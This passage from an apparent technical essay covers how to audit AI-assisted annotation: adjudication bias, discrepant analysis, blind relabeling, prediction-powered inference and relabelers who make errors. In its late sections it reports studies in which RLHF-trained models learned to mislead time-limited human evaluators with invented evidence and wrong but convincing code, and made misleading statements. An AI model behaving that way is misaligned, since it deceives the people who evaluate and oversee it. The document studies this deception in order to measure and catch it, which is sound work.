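In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied adjudication on a much larger scale. British screening programs have two people read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate. The researchers replaced the second reader with a Google AI system for about 45,600 past cases from two London centers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. They could tell which opinion was the AI's because its marks appeared on the images, while the human readers' opinions were on paper.

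The arbitrators rightly overruled the AI system in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer (74%). They wrongly overruled it in 93 cases of cancer, 80 of which were found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. The detection rates that Warren and colleagues report imply that the AI system had flagged about 105 of the cancers found later, so the arbitrators dismissed roughly three quarters of these correct warnings, about the same share as its false alarms.

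Arbitration removed much of what the AI system could have added. Before arbitration, a human reader paired with the AI system flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Overall, pairing a human reader with the AI system was still no worse than using two human readers, by the study's criteria.

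Some of the dismissals were reasonable. The AI system had failed to mark 36 of the 84 wrongly dismissed cancers with a recorded location. It was right to recall these women, but arbitrators who examined the areas it marked would have found no cancer there. The same problem arises in annotation when a critique correctly calls an answer flawed but points to the wrong sentence. The adjudicator should reject the allegation and still check the rest of the answer before calling it sound.

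An overlooked detail in a short text may be easier to confirm than a faint shadow on a mammogram. In *WhoSaidIt*, the original raters were nearly always right when they assigned an attribute to a speaker, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels. But they often missed about half the cases where an attribute applied, and the model found some of these. The project deliberately sampled about two disagreements for every agreement, so the raters probably missed a smaller share in the full collection. Some labels also changed because the project had revised its guidelines.

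### Errors that never reach the adjudicator

Settling all 82 of the checking rater's disputes correctly would raise accuracy from 91.8% to 94.0%. The remaining 60 errors are on items that nobody disputed, so they don't appear in the adjudication record.

An auditor who treated the adjudicated labels as the truth would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 94.0% and the rater's at 97.8%, when their true accuracies are 88.0% and 91.8%. The rater's undercorrection rate would appear to be zero, although it is 50%, because the only recorded assistant errors are those the rater caught.

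The next table shows the result of perfect adjudication for each rater, including the allegation checker, who checks only what the critique alleges. The unaided rater again judges before seeing the assistant's verdicts.

| Rater | Disputes | Disputes the rater wins | Errors left | Final accuracy | Assistant's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 120 | 88.0% | 100% |
| Checking rater | 82 | 60 | 60 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
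| Allegation checker | 80 | 80 | 40 | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Unaided rater | 246 | 98 | 22 | 97.8% | 90.2% |

The unaided rater is the least accurate of the four but leaves the fewest errors after adjudication, because independent judgment exposes more of the assistant's mistakes. This rater requires three times as many adjudications as the checking rater, and the result assumes that the unaided rater and the assistant err independently. The advantage shrinks when the adjudicator is fallible. If a second, independent unaided rater broke the ties, final accuracy would be 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for the checking rater.

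The same bias occurs in medical research, in a practice called *discrepant analysis*. Researchers compared a new test with an imperfect older one, retested only the samples on which the two disagreed, and used the results to correct the older test's answers. Hadgu (1996) criticized this practice in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, which discussed studies of DNA tests for chlamydia. It makes the new test look too accurate, even when the retest is perfect. Hadgu also objected on principle, in a later paper titled *Discrepant analysis*, that a new test should not help determine who has the disease. An assistant plays the same role when its verdicts determine which labels people review.

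The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises test makers against correcting results by retesting only the people on whom two tests disagree. In its hypothetical example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people. A perfect retest of the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight. If researchers correct the older test's results accordingly, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 cases of the disease (98%). It actually detects 44 of 51 (86%), because both tests missed six people who had the disease and wrongly diagnosed one who did not.

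The FDA points out that even settling disputes by coin flip would improve the apparent result. If an operation settled the checking rater's 82 disputes this way, on average the assistant's agreement with the labels would rise from 91.8% to 95.9%, while the accuracy of the labels would fall from 91.8% to 89.9%.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* evaluated a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, the test disagreed with the reference method on three specimens. After the researchers retested those specimens, the measured share of infections the test detected rose from 91% to 100%, and the share of uninfected specimens it correctly identified rose from 96% to 100%.

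However, the uncorrected figures can be less accurate. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) note in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that resolving disagreements always raises the estimates but doesn't always move them further from the truth. The assistant scores 75.4% against the unaided rater's labels. Adjudication raises this to 90.2%, much closer to its true accuracy of 88%. With the checking rater, adjudication raises the score from 91.8% to 94.0%, further from the truth. An auditor can't tell which has happened without also checking some items on which the rater and assistant agreed.

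One of the two London centers partly solves this by arbitrating every case that either reader recalls, while the other arbitrates only disagreements. If an annotation operation adjudicated every answer that the checking rater or the assistant flagged, it would review 278 items instead of 82. A perfect adjudicator would then leave only 20 errors, all flaws that both the rater and the assistant had missed.

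Shared misses are common in radiology too. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the first reader had also missed 32 of the 45 cancers that second readers missed. Using AI as one reader can also create new shared misses. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a human reader paired with an AI system missed 40 cancers that two human readers had detected.

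### What adjudication records can measure

Records of disputes give a better estimate of how often raters reject valid critiques. The checking rater wrongly rejects 22 of the assistant's verdicts and accepts 918. An auditor who assumed all accepted verdicts were right would estimate an overcorrection rate of 22/940, or 2.3%, close to the true 2.5%. But this requires adjudicators who can recognize a valid critique. When the London arbitrators wrongly dismissed a cancer warning, it would have gone on record as the AI system's mistake. Warren and colleagues could identify these cases only because they had more than three years of follow-up.

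The records are more useful if the adjudicator also notes whether the rater overlooked something, the critique was wrong, or the guidelines allow both answers. A rater who loses many disputes of a particular kind probably needs training, but if many raters lose disputes over the same rule, the rule is probably unclear. Sending some disputes to a second adjudicator helps to separate these causes, because if two experts read the same guideline differently, the rater is probably not at fault.

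In *WhoSaidIt*, for example, the original and revised labels of the speaker's gender agreed with a kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian, but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The paper attributes this to differences in how annotators inferred gender. The original guidelines had not settled whether a mention of the speaker's partner was enough evidence (under the revised ones, it usually was not), so retraining individual English raters would not have addressed the cause.

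An operation can also sort the assistant's mistakes by type. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers removed 63% of the AI system's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. They could calculate these rates because biopsies and two years of follow-up had established which women had cancer. An ordinary adjudication record identifies the false allegations that raters rejected but not the ones they believed, so it undercounts the kinds of mistake that most often persuade raters.

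Lost disputes are a poor basis for ranking raters. The copier never loses one, while the unaided rater loses 148.

These analyses all require an operation to keep the rater's first label and the assistant's verdict alongside the final label. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, took a similar approach. The researchers investigated disagreements and reported the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

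### Keeping disagreement in the data

Some disputes have no right answer. Beck distinguishes objective tasks, where the goal is to find the true label, from "perspectivist" ones, where disagreement is information about how people see the same item. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, a single label of "toxic" hides that two did not, and a model trained on such labels can't learn which comments divide people. Adjudication can also replace a minority's view with that of whoever happens to be the senior reviewer.

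There are good reasons to settle disagreements anyway. *WhoSaidIt* acknowledges that disagreement on subjective tasks is often systematic rather than random, but treats it as a sign that the definitions need clarifying, and gives each text a single yes or no for each attribute. Duolingo uses the labels to match sentences to characters in its app, and a consistent rule is more useful for that than a record of opinions. A distribution of labels can also preserve careless mistakes as if they were opinions, and measuring a distribution well takes many raters. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, the 95% interval for the share of all raters who would agree is 23% to 88%.

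Assistance complicates this choice because suggestions can make raters agree more, as they did in the New York experiment. The spread of ratings collected after raters see a critique therefore partly reflects the assistant's influence. Teams that want to preserve differences of opinion should record ratings before showing the critique, and should not count the assistant's verdict as another person's vote.

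Many tasks mix fact and opinion. A rater who scores a chatbot's reply from one to seven may be judging both whether it is true and whether it is pleasant to read. The operation could ask about these separately, adjudicate disputes over facts, and keep every rater's score for style. If a critique points out a factual error that a rater missed, the rater can revise the overall score, and the operation can keep both scores.

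## Relabeling a random sample without the assistant

Even perfect adjudication leaves 60 wrong labels in the checking rater's work, all on answers where the rater and the assistant agree. To find out how many such errors there are, an auditor has to examine undisputed answers.

The auditor draws answers at random after the raters have finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the ones in the audit. Qualified people who didn't label these answers the first time then relabel them blind. If they saw the first label and left half of the errors unchanged, as Statistics Sweden expected of its dependent checkers, an error rate of 6.5% would look like 3.3%.

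### How precise a random sample is

The 60 wrong labels are 6.5% of the 918 on which the checking rater and the assistant agree. If relabelers judge a random $n$ of these 918 answers and never make mistakes, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the error rate. For 300 relabeled answers, this is 2.8 percentage points. The margin shrinks when the sample is a large part of the batch, because the auditor then knows the truth about much of it. Multiplying by $\sqrt{(918-300)/917}$ reduces it to 2.3 points, or about 21 labels. This correction applies only if the auditor wants to know about these 918 answers, and not about the rater's future work.

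The auditor can now estimate the undercorrection rate, which the adjudication record could not supply. The rater corrected 60 of the assistant's errors in the disputes and missed an estimated 60 more, give or take 21, so the rate is between about 39% and 57%.

Relabeling a sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in the dataset. On average, the relabelers would find about 20 of the 60 wrong labels. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 2,350 relabeled answers in a very large dataset with the same error rate. Finding no errors doesn't prove there are none. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors 5% of the time.

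### Sampling more where errors are likely

The auditor can get a narrower interval from the same 300 answers by dividing the agreements into groups. If the checking rater corrects both kinds of assistant error equally often, the groups look like this:

| Rater and assistant both say | Answers | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 196 | 40 | 20.4% |
| Sound | 722 | 20 | 2.8% |

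The best sample size for each group is proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of answers in the group and $p_h$ is its error rate. This gives 120 answers from the first group and 180 from the second. The relabelers would find about 29 errors on average, or 9.8% of the sample. The auditor then reweights, as with a gold set built from the assistant's errors, counting each answer in the first group as 1.6 answers and each in the second as 4.0. The estimate is then 6.5% again, with a margin of 1.9 points instead of 2.3.

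The auditor doesn't know the error rates in advance, but a rough guess from a small pilot is enough. Sampling too heavily from the suspicious group loses the advantage. If the relabelers judged all 196 answers in that group, they would have only 104 judgments left for the other 722 answers, and the margin of error would return to 2.3 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes the auditor wants to know how often the chatbot gives flawed answers, rather than how often the labels are wrong. The 300 relabeled answers give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. The raters' labels on thousands of other answers give a more precise estimate, but it is biased if the raters flag too many or too few answers as flawed.

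Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. They use the small trusted sample to measure the bias in the cheap labels, then subtract that bias from the large-scale estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the cheap label and $Y$ the trusted one, each 1 for "flawed" and 0 for "sound". The first sum covers the $N$ items with only a cheap label, and the second covers the $n$ items with both. The 95% interval is

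$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the cheap labels' errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the cheap labels themselves. For a simple average, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, this is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Their method extends the idea to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

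Suppose raters who work like the checking rater have labeled 10,300 answers, 20% of which are flawed, and specialists relabel a random 300 of them. The raters flagged 23.4% of all the answers. In the relabeled sample, they wrongly flagged 5.8% of the answers and missed flaws in another 2.4%, so they flagged 3.4 percentage points too many. Subtracting 3.4 points from 23.4% gives the true rate of 20.0%.

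The variance is 0.081 for the errors and 0.179 for the raters' labels, which gives a margin of 3.3 points. The 300 relabeled answers alone would give a margin of 4.5 points, and getting down to 3.3 would take about 557 relabeled answers. If the auditor simply trusted the raters' other 10,000 labels, the interval would run from 22.6% to 24.2%, which looks very precise but doesn't contain the true value.

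Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labeled images with the method and 449 without it. A confidence interval that treated the computer's classifications as correct did not contain the true share.

The method needs a trusted sample drawn at random from the same population as the other items. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, the AI-assisted labels must also be independent of the data used for the estimate. If an operation adjusts its assistant using the 300 relabeled answers, the assistant will make fewer mistakes on those answers than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. The correction will also be too small if raters know which answers will be relabeled and take more care over them.

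### Tuning the correction

Poor cheap labels don't bias the result, but they can make it less precise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original intervals can be worse than intervals from the trusted labels alone, and fixes this by adjusting how much the cheap labels count. In effect, each $f$ in the formula for $\hat\theta$ is multiplied by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

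The table compares cheap labels from three kinds of rater, with 300 relabeled answers and 10,000 others. The last column shows the share of relabeling the tuned method would save with a very large number of cheap labels.

| Source of cheap labels | Original margin | Tuned margin | Relabeling saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 0% |
| Unaided rater | 4.7 points | 3.8 points | 29% |
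| Copier | 4.0 points | 3.5 points | 43% |
| Checking rater | 3.3 points | 3.0 points | 58% |

The copier submits the assistant's labels unchanged, so an operation can save 43% without employing a rater. Using the checking rater's labels raises the saving to 58%. With the original method, using the unaided rater's labels would make the interval slightly wider than ignoring them would.

The fraction of trusted labels saved is the square of the correlation between cheap and trusted labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi use this relationship in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) to choose among automatic scores for comparing translation systems. They tested the method on six datasets by hiding most of the human scores and repeatedly drawing small samples. Intervals based only on a language model's scores were very narrow, but contained the true difference between two systems about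 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined human and automatic scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

With few trusted labels, however, the standard significance test could produce false positives too often. Gao and colleagues therefore offer another test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, though it requires assumptions about symmetry.

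*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) applies related methods to text that language models have annotated for statistical analysis. It finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, rather than only the most likely label, can make the combined estimate noticeably more efficient. An assistant that reports a 55% chance of a flaw gives the auditor more information than one that reports only "flawed".

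### When most raters are unreliable

An auditor may also want to know which labels to keep when many raters are careless or dishonest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a requester can select good items by personally checking only a few, even if the unreliable raters collude and are the majority.

The method assigns items to raters at random and looks for large groups whose ratings fit a common ranking. If a share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, they form one such group, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. The requester rates some random items and uses those ratings to choose among the groups. The requester's ratings are necessary because dishonest raters could copy the reliable group's pattern but apply it to the wrong items. The requester could not then tell from the raters' data alone which group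 was honest.

To select the best share $\beta$ of items, with average quality at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible selection, the number of ratings has to grow roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{for the requester} \qquad \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{for each rater}$$

The number of ratings needed from the requester and from each rater doesn't depend on how many items there are, as long as the number of raters grows with the number of items. But if half the raters are reliable and the requester wants the best 80% of items with a loss of at most 0.1, the requester needs to rate 125 items and each rater 100,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Only the requester's share is practical, though Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for raters can probably be improved.

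Reliable raters must also make independent errors and broadly agree with the requester about which items are better. If everyone sees the same assistant's suggestions, there may be no group whose errors are independent. The guarantee covers the selected items, not the raters' honesty. In the running example, copiers match the truth more often than unaided raters do, so the copiers could well do better on the requester's checks.

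### Relabelers who make mistakes

All these methods treat the requester's or relabelers' judgment as the standard. If a share $e$ of the original labels is wrong, a share $r$ of the new labels is wrong, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the items, then with two possible labels they disagree on

$$D = e + r - 2b$$

Suppose a task has two possible labels, and the dataset is wrong on 6.5% of items and the relabelers on 8%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 0.5% of items (6.5% × 8%), and the two sets of labels disagree on 13.5%. An auditor who counted every disagreement as an error in the dataset would report about twice the true rate.

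If the auditor knows the relabelers' error rate, solving the equation recovers the original one:

$$e = \frac{D-r}{1-2r}$$

This is the formula we used to correct the unaided rater's flags in the section on planted flaws, here with the same error rate for flawed and sound items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges under its usual name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Even when $r$ is known exactly, the margin for 300 relabeled answers grows from 2.8 to 4.6 points. A small error in $r$ also shifts the estimate. An auditor who believed that relabelers were wrong 5% of the time would estimate an error rate of 9.4%, and one who believed 10% would estimate 4.4%.

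*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes a judge who does better than random guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately, particularly when comparing two models with a single estimate of the judge's error rates. The same problem can arise when an operation compares two teams of raters. Suppose both teams' labels are wrong 6.5% of the time, but relabelers err on 8% of the first team's items and 12% of the second team's, which are harder. If the auditor uses 8% for both, the second team will appear to be wrong 10.7% of the time.

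Correlated errors are worse. Suppose relabelers are still wrong 8% of the time overall, but they repeat half of the errors that the rater and assistant share. The disagreement rate is then exactly 8%. An auditor who assumed independence would subtract 8% and conclude the dataset contained no errors.

Having a more senior expert review every disagreement is safer. If that expert is always right, the estimate is 6.0% when relabelers' errors are independent and 3.3% when they repeat half of the shared errors. Both estimates are too low, as happens whenever only disagreements are reviewed, but they are less misleading than an estimate of zero. Using three relabelers per item would help with independent errors, because the majority would be wrong only 1.8% of the time, but it would not help with shared errors.

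The auditor can measure some of these mistakes by mixing gold items and planted flaws into the relabelers' work. The best test items are ones that both a rater and the assistant previously got wrong. Because these items come from past audits, they don't include errors that the relabelers also missed.

### Relabelers who use AI

Relabelers may secretly use a chatbot, as other raters do. Suppose they judge perfectly but copy the original assistant's verdict on a random fifth of the items where the original rater and the assistant agreed. Their labels will match the dataset on those items even where it is wrong, so the measured error rate falls from 6.5% to 5.2%. A different chatbot would hide only the errors it shares with the original assistant, so the drop would be smaller.

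Supervision is more practical here than in ordinary labeling. At ten minutes each, 300 answers take 50 hours, and an operation could have people do that work on monitored computers without internet access. If the sample were 300 code reviews that took 50 minutes each, like those in the CriticGPT study, the work would take 250 hours. Removing internet access could make the relabelers less accurate if the task requires looking up facts.

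### Answers trained to win approval

Blind relabeling hides the assistant's opinion, but relabelers still have to read the answer under review. If a model has learned to write wrong answers that look right, such an answer can independently mislead both the original rater and the relabeler.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval has this effect. One task was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs. They trained small models with rewards that imitated human judgments, using two rewards for the questions and one for the programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

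The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could run the code. People without time limits produced the reference labels. Three to five of them determined each correct answer for the reading task, and for the programs they wrote an average of 34 tests per problem.

| Training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
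|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall approval also rose, by 6.0 to 14.3 points, although the models gave hardly any more correct answers. The evaluators spent about as much time as before, or more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and with invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the evaluators' own tests.

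At these rates, a second time-limited evaluator in an audit would often repeat the first one's mistake. Before the task-specific training, a second evaluator judging independently would reject 59% of the wrong answers the first had approved, but only 35% after it. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers could be misled in the same way.

### Doubts about the experiment

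Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was unrealistic. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

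They repeated the training for one of the three setups, the reading task with general preferences. With the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

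The original researchers replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. This setup reasonably represents some labeling work, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about companies that give their models and raters the full material.

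The criticism concerns how the misleading answers arose more than how people responded to them. Evaluators approved more of the wrong answers after the model was trained, so an auditor should still expect relabelers with limited time to miss persuasive errors. How often ordinary training produces such errors is much less certain.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test set about marketplaces, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were literally true but misleading. The experiment didn't measure how many wrong answers a careful relabeler would approve.

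### Tasks that no expert can judge

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people with more time could find the right answer, so an operation could give its relabelers more time or the full set of tests. On the hardest tasks, such as judging a long research argument, there may be no available expert who can tell whether the answer is right. Blind relabeling then measures how often the dataset agrees with experts, and it would count a rater's correct label as an error if the experts were wrong.

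Later events can settle some answers, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program fails, as follow-up did for the disputed cases in the London mammogram study. Steinhardt and colleagues mention work by Paul Christiano in which raters predict an item's quality and then observe it. The aim is to limit honest raters' mistakes even when other raters are adversarial.

An auditor can use such outcomes as trusted labels in prediction-powered inference if they are available for a random sample, but usually they aren't. People find bugs in programs they use heavily but may never find those in neglected programs. The auditor could choose answers at random and pay for thorough follow-up on each, but the results may arrive after the company has trained a model on the labels.

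An auditor can also test the audit itself on easier questions that experts can settle. Less expert relabelers answer these questions blind, and the auditor checks how many errors they miss. For example, junior programmers could audit code that senior programmers understand well. If the juniors miss 40% of the errors the seniors know about, the seniors' own audits of harder code may miss a similar share.

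That last step is a guess, because experts may fail on hard problems for different reasons than juniors fail on easy ones, and questions that experts can settle may not contain the errors that would fool experts. Repeating the test with relabelers at several skill levels would at least show whether the share of missed errors changes in a regular way with skill. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, which they list as a limitation.
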